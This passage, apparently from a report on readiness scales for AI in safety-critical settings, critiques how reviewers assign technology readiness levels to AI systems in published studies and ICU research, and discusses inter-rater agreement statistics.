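The largest gap is in the evidence that ratings on these scales predict later outcomes. The case for the HRL rests mainly on how often people's mistakes contribute to accidents. *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)* puts the share of accidents and incidents that involve human error at 60 to 90%, and Johnsen and Aminoff attribute 50 to 80% of accidents to poor human factors design. These wide ranges depend heavily on what investigators count as a cause. Even the top figure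 would show only that the problem is large, not whether using the HRL reduces it.

Lavin and colleagues make a similar argument, citing a literature review of more than 2,000 studies that applied machine learning to COVID-19. It found that none of the models was fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods or bias. Better reviews during development might have caught those flaws, but nobody has shown that MLTRL's reviews would have.

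A proper test would be to rate a few dozen systems before deployment, on both the TRL and a broader scale such as the HRL, and then count their failures over several years. If systems with the same TRL but a lower HRL had more accidents, that would justify the extra work of using the second scale. The TRL has only modest support of this kind, from studies of delays in weapon programmes, but the broader scales have even less.

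Until someone runs such a test, the new scales are more useful as sources of questions than as scores. A buyer can keep the TRL, which most suppliers already understand, and attach a short list of conditions that the system doesn't yet meet. For the deterioration alarm, a ward manager could act the same day on an entry such as "TRL 9 for adults on general wards; untested on dialysis patients and with agency staff; nobody authorised to switch it off".

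## How reviewers assign a level when the authors did not

Someone reviewing published research usually has only an article written to answer some other question, whereas the raters of the deterioration alarm could consult three years of hospital records. Bach and colleagues reviewed 24 articles about people working with AI-enabled systems and had to work out from each one how mature the system was.

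The reviewers wanted to use the levels as a guide to each study's setting, so a rating is useful only if it describes the system as the participants encountered it, rather than the same product in some other use.

### Finding the articles

The reviewers searched four databases for work published between January 2011 and 20 April 2023. They found 640 articles, read 144 in full and kept 24. To qualify, an article had to be in English, peer-reviewed and empirical, and it had to examine how users interact with an AI-enabled system in a safety-critical industry. Its participants also had to be representative of the system's intended users, a requirement many articles did not meet.

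Seventeen of the 24 studies were about healthcare, three about driving, two about construction, and one each about nuclear energy and space. They were mostly small, with a mean of about 27 participants and a range of 4 to 129.

Because of these criteria, the review contains no systems at levels 1 or 2, where there is nothing yet for a participant to use. Level 3 is the earliest stage at which someone can react to a system's output, even if the system is only a model that has labelled some stored images.

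### From an article to a level

Three reviewers independently extracted information from each article. They assigned a level by comparing what they found in the article and on the provider's website with the JRC rubric. They settled disagreements by consensus, and when two levels fitted a system, they chose the lower one.

The lower level is the safer choice because a readiness level is a claim that a system has passed certain tests. If an article leaves it unclear whether a prototype ran in a realistic setting or only in a laboratory, the evidence establishes only the laboratory test. Overrating a tool can also do more harm than underrating it, because a hospital may skip a trial that would have protected patients, whereas underrating may only lead it to run a trial it didn't need.

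The drawback is that the rule assigns the lower level in every doubtful case. Suppose ten systems could each be at level 4 or 5, and half of them are really at 5. The rule puts all ten at level 4. The review has eleven systems at level 4 and only one at level 5. The rule would produce this pattern, but we would also see it if few research teams got beyond the laboratory. Readers can't tell which explanation is right because the review's table gives every system a single level and doesn't mark the doubtful ones.

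Assigning too low a level also does more harm in research on behaviour than in purchasing. If reviewers record a system in daily use as a laboratory prototype, they will count the habits of its experienced users as the reactions of laboratory volunteers.

The three reviewers settled on levels by consensus, but the paper gives no statistic for how often they agreed beforehand. From the paper alone, a reader can't tell whether they initially agreed on 23 systems or on 12. For measures of reliability, the paper refers readers to the review's registration on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans and data.

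Comparing the two versions of the review gives a rough check on the stability of the ratings. Bach and colleagues released the first version in October 2023 and a revised version in August 2024. *Unpacking Human-AI interaction (HAII) in safety-critical industries* (Bach, 2023) summarises the first version, which started from 481 articles and included 13. Twelve of those 13 systems are also in the revised version, with the same levels. This is only weak evidence that the levels are right, because the same team produced both versions and may have carried the ratings over.

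### The levels in the review

| TRL | Number of systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | A model that classifies suspicious areas in mammograms |
| 4 | 11 | A chatbot for people with burnout; software that hands control of a car back to the driver |
| 5 | 1 | A swarm of small indoor drones |
| 6 | 3 | A robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease sort their medicines; a system that warns road workers about approaching vehicles |
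| 7 | 0 | |
| 8 | 4 | A construction safety chatbot, a blood transfusion calculator, a social robot and a self-diagnosis chatbot |
| 9 | 0 | |

The median is level 4. By these ratings, two-thirds of the 24 systems were still at the laboratory stage, and only four were above level 6.

The distribution of levels depends heavily on which databases the reviewers searched. For the first version they searched two, and four of the 13 systems (31%) were at level 8. For the revised version they searched four databases over the same publication dates, which added twelve systems, none above level 6, and lowered the share at level 8 to 17%. Eleven of the twelve new articles had appeared in journals or conference proceedings of the Association for Computing Machinery, where studies of user interfaces often present a new design.

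The gap at level 7 is harder to explain. Researchers who get permission to test a prototype on a ward with current patients may prefer to measure patient outcomes and say little about how staff use the system, and their articles would then not meet the review's criteria. The absence of level 9 is probably due in part to the lower-level rule, because articles seldom include the operating records that would separate level 9 from level 8, and a rater in doubt would choose 8.

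### Four products at level 8

The review's table labels all four systems at level 8 "commercial product/service (certified)". That label comes from the JRC report's summary table and reflects one of the two readings of level 8. In their conclusion, Bach and colleagues call the four systems commercial products that people could also use outside the settings in the articles. This suggests that the ratings apply to the products rather than to what the studies tested, which was sometimes different.

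**The construction chatbot** appears in the review under the name Telegram. Telegram had more than 700 million active users a month in 2022, so it is at level 9 as a messaging app. But in *Can a chatbot enhance hazard awareness in the construction industry?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested four small chatbots they had built to run inside Telegram, not the app itself. Each chatbot shows the user a few photographs of building work, asks about the hazards, and then explains the danger, such as an exposed electrical wire or a worker at a height without a safety belt. A session takes five to ten minutes.

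The study had valid results from 38 people, who were design engineers, newly qualified engineers or site workers. Half of them did the training. On the fifth day, everyone looked at two new photographs on a computer for ten seconds each, while software tracked how long their eyes rested on the hazards. In a simple comparison, the training made no statistically significant difference for either photograph (p = 0.12 and 0.74). Zhu and colleagues also fitted a model to just 12 group averages, which included work experience and the complexity of the scene. In that model, the effect of training came closer to statistical significance but still missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.063).

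The set-up fits level 6 because the chatbots were working prototypes on their intended platform, and people from the construction industry used them. Level 7 would require something like a building firm using them in its ordinary safety training. The weak results are a reason to consider level 5, because a demonstration should show that the prototype does its job. Nobody has checked whether trained workers notice more hazards on a real site, either. A range of 5 to 6 seems fair, well below 8.

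The chatbots may not even be AI-enabled systems. They appear to follow a fixed script, and the study describes no trained model inside them. The AI it does describe is in the eye-tracking software.

The reviewers put a similar system, a chatbot for people with burnout, at only level 4, although it runs on Rasa, an existing platform for building conversational software. They evidently rated the new application and ignored the maturity of the platform. By the same approach, the construction chatbots could not have reached level 8.

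The level assigned to the **Blood Utilization Calculator** is much better supported. The calculator is part of the electronic health record at a university hospital in Wisconsin. A doctor chooses a target blood value for an adult patient, and the calculator recommends how many units of red blood cells to give. For *Clinicians’ Perceptions of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Blood Utilization Calculator*, Choudhury, Asan and Medow (2022) interviewed ten clinicians who had used it at least once a week for at least a year, so the study covered the same product and use that the reviewers rated.

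That use might even support level 9. The hospital had installed and deployed the calculator, as the rubric requires, and there is some evidence about its effects. Connor, Raife and colleagues (2018) reported in *The blood utilization calculator, a target‐based electronic decision support algorithm* that the calculator increased the use of single-unit transfusions in a large academic medical centre, which is useful because hospitals often give patients more blood than they need. Choudhury and colleagues add that patients reached the target in more than 96% of the transfusions that doctors prescribed with its help.

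The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the three papers that Choudhury and colleagues cite for it were about organ donors, whose care may differ from other patients' care. The doctor sets the target, so reaching it shows that the calculator worked out the right amount of blood for that target, but not that the patient needed the transfusion. The clinicians interviewed typically trusted the calculator when it agreed with them or when the patient was a standard case, so the transfusions it guided may have been the easier ones.

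*Factors influencing clinicians' willingness to use an AI-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians accepted only about 49% of the system's recommendations. The rubric lists an "operational concept" that has been implemented successfully, so whether low acceptance should affect the level depends on what the rater takes that concept to be. If it is a calculator that gives correct advice, low acceptance is an adoption problem and the level stands. If it is reducing unnecessary transfusions in a hospital, the calculator has only partly succeeded.

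Some clinicians also tried the calculator on children or on patients with sickle cell disease, groups its makers hadn't designed it for. These attempts don't lower its level for ordinary adult patients, and that level doesn't apply to the other groups.

Level 9 is therefore defensible for adults with ordinary needs in that hospital. Level 8 is the cautious choice, because the interview study doesn't identify the version, mention a regulator's approval or give separate results for those patients. The evidence fits a range of 8 to 9 better than either level alone.

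**Pepper** is a humanoid robot from SoftBank Robotics. For *Interactions between healthcare robots and older people in Japan* (2021), researchers observed it at two healthcare institutions, where it led older people through an exercise programme and talked with them as they exercised. The exercise software was a separate product. Sugimoto, Yasuhara and colleagues observed patients using the same kind of software in 2018, and their paper, *Characteristics of Transactive Relationship Phenomena among Older Adults*, names another company, Xing, as its maker.

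The robot may be at level 8 or 9 as a general product, but the combined system can't be more mature than the exercise software. That software ran in real care institutions with its intended users, so level 7 is reasonable. Level 8 would be fair if Xing had finished the software and put it on sale.

The conversation is harder to rate. In *Development Issues of Healthcare Robots*, a later study of Pepper with older adults who had dementia, the software let a person control the robot's words and head movements remotely. If a person chooses the words, a successful conversation is no evidence that the robot can hold one by itself. A reviewer rating any talking robot should check whether a person or the software chose its words.

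The review puts NAO, the robot that helped people with Parkinson's disease sort their medicines, at level 6, even though it is a commercial humanoid robot like Pepper. The reviewers seem to have rated NAO and the burnout chatbot as applications, but Pepper as a product.

**DoctorBot** asks people about their symptoms and helps them work out what might be wrong. According to Bach and colleagues' review, the study had two parts, with 13 and 48 participants, who answered a questionnaire about how they perceived the system and how much they trusted it. Those answers can't establish a readiness level, because people might give the same scores to a polished demonstration and to a service that had already advised a million patients. The use in the study is therefore best left unrated. DoctorBot may well deserve level 8 as a product, but the review's tables don't name a regulator that certified it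 or report how often its diagnoses were right.

| System | Level in the review | Level of the product | Level of the use studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction chatbots | 8 | 9, for Telegram as a messaging app | 5 to 6 |
| Blood Utilization Calculator | 8 | 8 to 9 | 8 to 9 |
| Pepper | 8 | 8 to 9, as a general robot | 7 to 8, for leading exercises |
| DoctorBot | 8 | Possibly 8 | Not enough evidence |

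On these ratings, only one or two of the four uses reached level 8, and the review's gap at level 7 may not be real. Only the calculator study clearly involves people who had used a finished system in their daily work, so readers who want to know how people behave with mature systems may have only one such study, not the four the review seems to offer.

### Where the errors come from

Articles about interaction describe the participants and questionnaires in detail, but often include little about deployment. In the calculator study, only one sentence of the results mentions that the participants had used the system every week for at least a year. This is the most important fact for a rater, and one who read only the abstract would have missed it. Leaving out deployment details usually lowers a rating, because a rater can't give credit for an unreported trial.

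Providers' websites tend to have the opposite effect. A company has an incentive to describe a small trial as a deployment, and its website may cover a newer version of the product or a different use than the article does. A website is good evidence that a product is on sale, but it doesn't reliably show how well the product works.

Journal articles can have a milder form of the same problem. Medow, one of the interview study's three authors, also co-wrote all three papers it cites for the calculator's performance. The results may be sound, but a rater should record that they are not independent.

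A system can also change after the article comes out. The oldest studies in the review date from 2019, including one of a tool for prostate cancer pathology that the reviewers put at level 3. That tool could now be a certified product, or its developers could have abandoned it. The reviewers also used websites, and a rating that combines an article from 2019 with a website from 2023 may not be correct for either year. Researchers studying behaviour need the system's level at the time participants used it. A buyer needs the current level, and an old article is only a starting point for finding it.

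These errors can raise or lower the assigned level, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A commercial product has a website that can inflate its level, but a laboratory prototype usually does not. Ratings based on both sources could therefore make the gap between prototypes and products look wider than it is.

The sample favours prototypes. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that they left out grey literature, the reports that companies, public bodies and others publish outside academic journals. Most of the evidence on mature systems is often found there. Almost none of the evidence on Waymo's cars would have met the review's criteria, because it isn't about how users interact with the car. Academic researchers also need something new to publish, and a new system is usually a prototype. The 24 levels therefore describe the systems in published research on human-AI interaction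 and are a poor guide to the maturity of the AI that hospitals and construction firms use.

### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can avoid most of these problems by recording a little more. The steps below keep the JRC rubric and the review's independent ratings, and add what the four cases show is missing.

1. Write one sentence that describes what the participants used, including the unit, the intended use, the users and their setting, and the version. Check that the system contains an AI component. If the researchers built a new application on a commercial platform, rate the application, and give the platform a separate entry if it matters.
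2. Choose the date to which the level applies, and don't use later evidence to raise it.
3. Look for evidence outside the article, starting with earlier papers about the same system and any public records of the regulator. Save a dated copy of the provider's website. Beside each fact, note whether the researchers observed it, cited it from elsewhere or took it from the provider.
4. Decide where the participants used the system. A laboratory points to level 4 or below, a realistic simulation to level 5 or 6, and the real setting to level 7 or above. Then use the rubric's questions to choose within that group, according to how complete the system was and whether it worked.
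5. If one missing fact would change the level, write to the authors. It is usually enough to ask where the system ran, whether anyone used it outside the study, and whether a person was controlling any part of it.
6. Have at least two people rate every system separately, and save their ratings before they discuss them. They can then agree on a final level, but the review should publish the original ratings as well.
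7. Record the final level, the piece of evidence that decided it, and the missing fact most likely to change it.

Some systems will still fit more than one level. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues marked such cases with error bars when they had only partial information, when the definitions of the levels were not precise enough, or when the specialists who checked the ratings disagreed. Each is also a good reason for a reviewer to give a range.

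When it is unclear what is being rated, reviewers should give separate ratings instead of a range. "Pepper: 7 to 9", for example, would combine a robot that anyone could buy with exercise software that may still have been a prototype. A very wide range is also of little use. If the evidence on DoctorBot fits any level from 4 to 8, "not enough evidence" is more informative.

When some systems have a range of levels, the simplest way to count them is to do it twice, once with the low end of every range and once with the high end. Of the four systems here, one is at level 8 or above in the low count and two are in the high count, with DoctorBot unrated. If a conclusion holds for only one count, it depends on the uncertain levels, and the reviewer should say so. An analysis that needs a single number for each system can use the lower level, as long as the table marks the systems for which the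 reviewers had to choose.

For the calculator, the finished record might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is rated | The Blood Utilization Calculator in the health records of one university hospital, for doctors who order red blood cells for adult patients; version unknown |
| Date | 2022, when the interview study came out |
| Observed in the study | Ten clinicians who had used it at least weekly for at least a year |
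| Cited from elsewhere | More single-unit transfusions; target reached in over 96% of transfusions, partly among organ donors |
| Taken from the provider | Nothing |
| Independence | One author of the interview study also co-wrote the performance studies |
| Outside the rating | Children, patients with sickle cell disease or internal bleeding, and blood orders for scheduled surgery |
| Level | 8 to 9 |
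| What would settle it | The hospital's own results for ordinary adult patients with one version of the calculator |

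## What readiness reviews of hospital AI have found

Reviewers of AI for intensive care have rated well over a thousand studies, compared with the 24 systems that Bach and colleagues rated. An intensive care unit (ICU) treats a hospital's sickest patients and records their vital signs around the clock, so researchers have plenty of data for training models. Three reviews, from 2020, 2021 and 2025, used nearly the same scale, so comparing them gives a rough picture of whether this research is getting closer to use in patient care.

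### Levels as types of study

In *Machine learning in intensive care medicine* (2020), Fleuren, Thoral and colleagues translated NASA's readiness levels into steps a doctor would recognise. Three intensive care doctors with data research experience and a machine learning specialist revised the wording until all four agreed.

| Level | Stage | What a typical study does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinical problem | Reviews the literature and defines a problem that machine learning might solve |
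| 2 | Proposed solution | Describes a planned model, its data and the outcomes of interest |
| 3 and 4 | Development | Trains a model on stored patient records and tests it on similar records |
| 5 | Validation | Tests the model on a different group of patients, often from other hospitals, but not in real time |
| 6 | Real-time testing | Runs the model on live hospital data without showing staff the results |
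| 7 | Use in the workflow | Shows staff the results and checks safety and ease of use |
| 8 | Clinical outcomes | Compares patients treated with and without the model, in a randomised trial or before and after its introduction |
| 9 | Routine use | Follows the model over the long term in ordinary care |

The panel merged levels 3 and 4 after rating a first batch of 20 papers. The JRC rubric separates those levels by whether the parts work together as a system, but a paper about a prediction model often doesn't describe a system around it.

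This version is easier to apply than the JRC rubric because a rater can usually find the type of study in an article's methods section. But some levels have a different meaning. Clinical level 5 requires only stored records from a new group of patients, which would still be level 4 on NASA's scale. Clinical level 8 requires a comparison of patient outcomes, whereas the JRC's level 8 requires a finished and certified product. A university prototype that is never sold could therefore reach clinical level 8 even if a certified product with hundreds of customers has not.

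### The three reviews

Fleuren and colleagues selected papers from an earlier review of machine learning in intensive care, excluding those about children or published before 2008. Three of the researchers rated the remaining 172 papers. At least one intensive care doctor read each paper, and two panel members settled disagreements.

Van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues (2021), in *Moving from bytes to bedside*, searched the literature from July 1991 to July 2020 and found 494 studies of adult patients. Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, continued that search to June 2024 and found 1,263 more. Both teams used the clinical scale, but neither article names the people who assigned the levels or reports how often they agreed.

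| Level | 2020 review (172 papers) | 2021 review (494 papers) | 2025 review (1,263 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or below | 160 (93%) | 441 (89%) | 936 (74%) |
| 5 | 8 (5%) | 35 (7%) | 302 (24%) |
| 6 | 2 (1%) | 8 (2%) | 5 (0.4%) |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 (0.4%) |
| 8 | 2 (1%) | 10 (2%) | 15 (1%) |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the 2021 review, a study's readiness level corresponds almost entirely to its design. The review contains 441 studies that used stored records without testing the model on outside data, 35 that used stored records and did test it on outside data, 8 that observed patients during treatment, and 10 clinical trials. These four counts exactly match the counts at each level. Such ratings are easy to repeat, and van de Sande and colleagues published the level of every study, so other researchers can check them.

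One label can, however, cover very different evidence. The reviewers put all ten trials at level 8. One of these trials had three heart surgery patients, and its only listed result is that the model predicted suitable drugs and infusion rates. That trial fits level 7 better under Fleuren's definitions. The level 7 row may therefore be empty because of how the reviewers sorted the studies.

Seven of the ten trials found a significant improvement for patients. The most encouraging case is InSight, a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After development and validation, it was tested in two trials. In a randomised trial with 142 patients, those whose doctors received the warnings had shorter stays and were less likely to die. In a non-randomised study of 1,328 patients, sepsis-related deaths fell by 60%. The second result is weaker evidence because, without random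 assignment, other changes in the hospital may explain part of the fall.

### Whether more models reach patients

Staff see a model's results only from level 7 upwards, so the studies at levels 7 and 8 are the ones in which AI could affect a patient's care. They made up 1.2% of studies in the 2020 review, 2.0% in the 2021 review and 1.6% in the 2025 review. The share has not grown, and with so few studies the differences could easily be due to chance. The 2020 and 2021 reviews cover many of the same years and probably many of the same papers, so the important comparison is between the 2021 and 2025 reviews.

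Such studies have become much more frequent, though. Van de Sande and colleagues found ten in 29 years, about one every three years. Berkhout and colleagues found 20 in just under four years, about five a year. The share stayed flat because the number of papers on new models also increased.

Berkhout and colleagues report that the share of papers above level 5 rose from 1% in 2020 to 3% in 2024. This may be the start of a trend, but the review includes only 25 papers above level 5, so a few more or fewer in one year would noticeably change the percentages.

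The clear change is at level 5, where the share of papers rose from 7% to 24%. In 2024 alone it was 34%. This is progress, but testing a model on outside data has also become easier. Of the studies in the 2025 review that developed a model, 46% used MIMIC, a public database of US intensive care records, and 6% used eICU, a similar database. A researcher can train a model on one and test it on the other without contacting a hospital.

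*Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine*, a 2024 article, attributes the surge in research to open-access databases. *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, a 2025 review, counts 1,307 publications based on them, of which 594 used machine learning. A model that relies only on these databases cannot pass level 5, because level 6 requires a live connection to a hospital's records.

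The level reached also depends on what the model does. About a third of the papers at level 5 or below describe models meant to predict which patients will die, but none of the 25 papers above level 5 do. One reason may be that a forecast of death doesn't tell a doctor what to do differently. Thirteen of the 25 describe models that analyse images or video.

A higher level also doesn't guarantee sound research. Both teams checked for bias with PROBAST, a standard checklist for studies of prediction models. The share of studies at low risk of bias barely changed, from 12% to 11%. The share at high risk fell from 81% to 53%, but the share that the reviewers could not judge rose from 7% to 37%, so much of the apparent improvement comes from papers that left out details the reviewers needed. Even at level 5, only 17% of recent studies had a low risk of bias.

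### Could the search explain the result?

The scale hardly changed between the 2021 and 2025 reviews. The main difference is that in the 2025 review, Berkhout and colleagues placed five feasibility studies at level 7, where the 2021 team had placed nothing. Adding levels 7 and 8 together removes this obstacle to comparing the reviews.

Berkhout and colleagues added search terms for generative AI and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Their review includes 70 studies of these kinds, all at level 5 or below. Leaving them out would raise the share of studies at levels 7 and 8 only from 1.6% to 1.7%.

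The rules for including a study matter more. The 2021 review rejected studies that used only data from outside the ICU. The 2025 review also rejected any model whose scope extended beyond the ICU, and its most common reason for excluding a study was that some or all of the data came from non-ICU patients. The larger InSight study also covered an emergency department and ordinary wards, so it would probably have failed the newer rule. Hospitals that buy a warning system may well want it on every ward, so the rule may have excluded some of the most mature products.

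The number of trials the exclusion rule removed is unknown. If it removed ten trials and nothing else, adding them back would raise the share to 2.4%. The rule could therefore hide modest growth, but it could hide a large shift towards the bedside only if it removed dozens of trials.

The results are also getting old. As of June 2024, Berkhout and colleagues found no study that had put a large language model into the clinical workflow of an ICU. Language models have improved so much since then that this finding is a poor guide to their use in ICUs in late 2026.

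### One test, several levels

Other reviews also use Fleuren's scale. *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems* (2025) applies it to software that collects patients' symptoms and assesses how urgently they need care. *Validating Digital Scribes* (2026) applies it to software that drafts notes from the audio of a consultation. But many reviews define the levels in their own way, so the levels they report are hard to compare.

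Fleuren and colleagues put silent testing, the shadow mode of MLTRL, at level 6. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a review from July 2026, puts it at level 5. On the unified scale in *RAIL*, it counts as evidence for level 7, and Lavin and colleagues include it among their tests for level 8. A hospital that ran the slide tool silently for a month could report any level from 5 to 8, depending on the scale it chose.

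Readiness ratings for AI in newborn care can differ widely. *Artificial Intelligence in NICU and PICU*, a 2022 article on intensive care for newborns and children, places most published systems at level 7. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*, a review from August 2026, places all 46 of its studies between levels 3 and 5, with most at 3. The difference in the tasks they cover is unlikely to explain a gap of several levels. The 2022 article also states that few or none of the systems had run in a real ICU for a significant time, which is hard to reconcile with level 7, so the lower ratings are more believable.

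Sayyari, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tried to end this confusion in *Toward a Unified Technology Readiness Ladder for Clinical Artificial Intelligence*. They found eight different frameworks in ten studies. Only two, MLTRL and CARE, covered the full range of levels. *Streamlining medical software development with CARE lifecycle and CARE agent* (Hart, Day and Garcia, 2025) describes CARE, a process for developing medical software. The frameworks agreed moderately well that developers should be able to show where their data came from by level 3, have tested the model on newly collected data by level 6, and be monitoring it in real use by level 9. Their coverage of cybersecurity, patients' own reports of their health, and control over models that keep learning was poor.

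Sayyari and colleagues then combined the frameworks into one scale by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and revise their answers after seeing those of the group. The scale has 105 input indicators and 14 output indicators. A developer might be able to fill in that many, but a reviewer working only from a journal article would have to leave most of them blank. Fleuren's scale is cruder, but a reviewer can use it. Sayyari and colleagues also found only four studies that linked readiness levels to measurable outcomes, so there is little evidence yet for choosing one set of indicators over another.

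Lim and Daruwalla (2026) argue in *Technology readiness is not clinical translation readiness* that technical maturity doesn't show whether a health technology is ready for adoption or will benefit patients, so they propose a separate scale.

### Maternal health and other industries

Marquardt and colleagues published a plan in *BMJ Open* in 2025 for a readiness review of AI in maternal health. The review will cover the leading direct causes of maternal death, such as heavy bleeding after birth and sepsis, in low- and middle-income countries, where more than 92% of maternal deaths occur. The plan contains no ratings. Two reviewers will independently screen studies from January 2015 to August 2025. They will also search grey literature, which the intensive care reviews did not set out to cover and which could include pilot projects that health ministries or charities ran without writing a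 journal article.

Reviews in other safety-critical industries often address different questions. Ali, Thinh and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI hybrids in safety-critical systems*, report that air traffic management makes only limited use of systems that combine human and AI abilities, because the stakes are high and AI can behave unpredictably. Gursel, Madadi and colleagues (2024), in *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors*, cover nuclear power, aviation, shipping and several other industries. They sort studies by whether a model describes past errors, predicts future ones, recommends an action or generates new data. These categories show a model's purpose but not its readiness, so a student project and an established control-room system could both be classed as predicting operators' errors.

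### Why counting papers does not measure deployment

None of the 1,757 studies in the two larger intensive care reviews reached level 9. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues, 2025) examined 34 systematic reviews and also found no evidence in them of routine, regulated use. Some ICUs may still rely on AI, since the reviews would have missed any use that nobody had published.

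Fleuren and colleagues knew that they had counted only published models, but they expected developers to publish any model that had been properly designed and tested. Berkhout and colleagues cite a review that makes this doubtful. It found detailed scientific publications on safety and efficacy for fewer than 2% of AI products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies can sell an approved product without publishing a journal article about it. In 2020, literature searches may have missed few approved models for intensive care, since van de Sande and colleagues found no additional ones when they checked a database of FDA-approved AI.

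Systems at level 9 are especially easy for reviews to miss, because a hospital that has used the same alarm for five years has little reason to write an article about it.

The reviews also count papers rather than systems. Two of the ten trials in the 2021 review tested InSight, and two more appear to have tested a single program for listing patients' medical problems, so the ten papers cover about eight systems. Berkhout and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow individual models from level to level. If every model reached patients and produced four papers on the way, one each for development, validation, silent testing and a clinical trial, only 25% of the papers would be at level 8. The observed 1% is still very low, but it should be compared with something like 25% rather than 100%.

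Rapid growth lowers the share further, because trials take time. The 2021 review counted 92 development papers from 2019, and the 2025 review counted 274 from 2023. Berkhout and colleagues found about four level 8 studies a year, which is 1.5% of the 274 models from 2023. But if a model typically takes four years to reach a trial, the 2023 trials tested models from 2019, and the rate is 4.3%. The four-year delay is only an assumption, but in a growing field, any delay makes the same-year rate understate the share of models that reach a trial.

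Most importantly, a count gives every paper the same weight. For example, a sepsis alarm used in 200 ICUs, each with 800 patients a year, would affect the care of 160,000 people annually, but it would appear in a readiness review as one paper or not at all. The 936 papers at level 4 or below describe models that had not yet guided anyone's treatment. If the alarm missed sepsis in patients with weakened immune systems, that fault would matter more to patients today than any fault in those models.

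To measure deployment, researchers would have to ask hospitals which AI systems they run, how many patients they use them for, and how often staff act on the results. Researchers could get much of this information from purchasing records and the systems' own logs, but only if hospitals and suppliers agreed to share them.

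## How far raters agree, and whether language models can rate

Any count of papers by level depends on who assigned the levels. If one reviewer would rate a sepsis model at level 5 and another at level 7, a table that shows most models at level 5 may reflect the reviewers as much as the models. Inter-rater agreement, how often independent raters give the same system the same level, shows how serious this problem is. When two raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but high agreement doesn't prove that the levels are right, because raters can make the same mistake.

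### Measuring agreement on an ordered scale

Suppose two reviewers independently rate ten hospital systems.

| System | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Second reviewer | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The two reviewers give five of the ten systems the same level, so exact agreement is 50%. Some of those matches could be luck, since even two tossed coins agree half the time (Statistics By Jim). Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Given how often each reviewer used each level, they would match on 15% of the systems by chance, so kappa is (0.50 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or 0.41.

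Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between levels 8 and 9 as no better than one between 1 and 9. Weighted kappa takes the order into account. In its most common form, it squares each gap between the two ratings and compares the average with what chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap observed / average squared gap expected by chance)

The reviewers are one level apart on five systems, so the observed average is 0.5. Pairing every rating from the first reviewer with every rating from the second, regardless of system, gives an expected average of 5.66. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5/5.66, or 0.91, which looks excellent. Agreement within one level is 100%.

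Yet the reviewers disagree about whether systems E, F and H have worked in their real settings, which is the question a hospital is most likely to ask. For each of these systems, one reviewer chose level 6 and the other level 7. If we ask only whether each system has reached level 7, the reviewers agree on seven of the ten and kappa falls to 0.35.

Both favorable figures give the step from level 6 to level 7 the same weight as any other. That makes them a poor guide for safety-critical uses, where a mistake about this step could lead a hospital to skip its first trial with real patients. A review should also report how often its raters agreed on whether each system had reached level 7.

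### How well people agree

Few studies have measured agreement between people who assign readiness levels. *Adaptation of the technology readiness levels for impact assessment in implementation sciences* (Salvador-Carulla, Woods and colleagues, 2024) found only 11 studies that had applied the levels in health or social research. Four were literature reviews, and one of the other seven had tested inter-rater reliability.

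Reviews of AI often settle disagreements by discussion, as Bach and colleagues did, and publish only the final levels. For *Validating Digital Scribes*, two reviewers rated 16 studies independently, but the methods section gives no figure for how often they agreed. *Artificial intelligence for Traditional Chinese Medicine classic formula development* states that it reports no agreement statistic because its authors didn't test reliability. They revised each rating until none of them objected, and published the evidence behind every score so others can check the ratings.

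The most detailed results come from a small pilot study of technologies in general, *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity* (Townes, 2025). Townes rewrote NASA's scale for university offices that license inventions and added a level 0 for bare ideas. Townes then invited 22 people experienced in assessing technology to rate ten inventions from summaries of one or two pages. Four rated all ten, then rated them again at least two weeks later without looking at their earlier answers.

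Townes published every rating, so readers can count the matches. Four raters form six pairs for each invention, which makes 60 comparisons in each round.

| Comparison | Same level | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters, first round | 6 of 60 (10%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Different raters, second round | 14 of 60 (23%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| Same rater, first and second rounds | 14 of 40 (35%) | 27 of 40 (68%) |

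The first row is what we would expect if the raters had picked numbers from 0 to 9 at random. The raters also disagreed about whether eight of the ten inventions had reached level 7, and in the second round they still disagreed about five. One rater never changed a rating by more than one level between rounds, while another changed three ratings by five levels.

Townes measures agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the inventions. One version of it is the same as weighted kappa. The ICC between raters was about 0 in the first round and 0.21 in the second (95% confidence interval from just below 0 to 0.61). It was about 0.55 for the same rater at two times.

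Four volunteers are too few to show how well raters agree in general, and the pilot was meant to test a method for a larger study. The volunteers also had only short summaries, and raters who could question the inventors would probably agree more often. But a reviewer who works from an abstract has similarly limited information.

Salvador-Carulla and colleagues found much better agreement with a checklist for health and social programmes. Seven raters assessed six real projects, with an ICC of 0.70. After the researchers improved the checklist and the project summaries, ten raters assessed the same six projects, with an ICC of 0.90.

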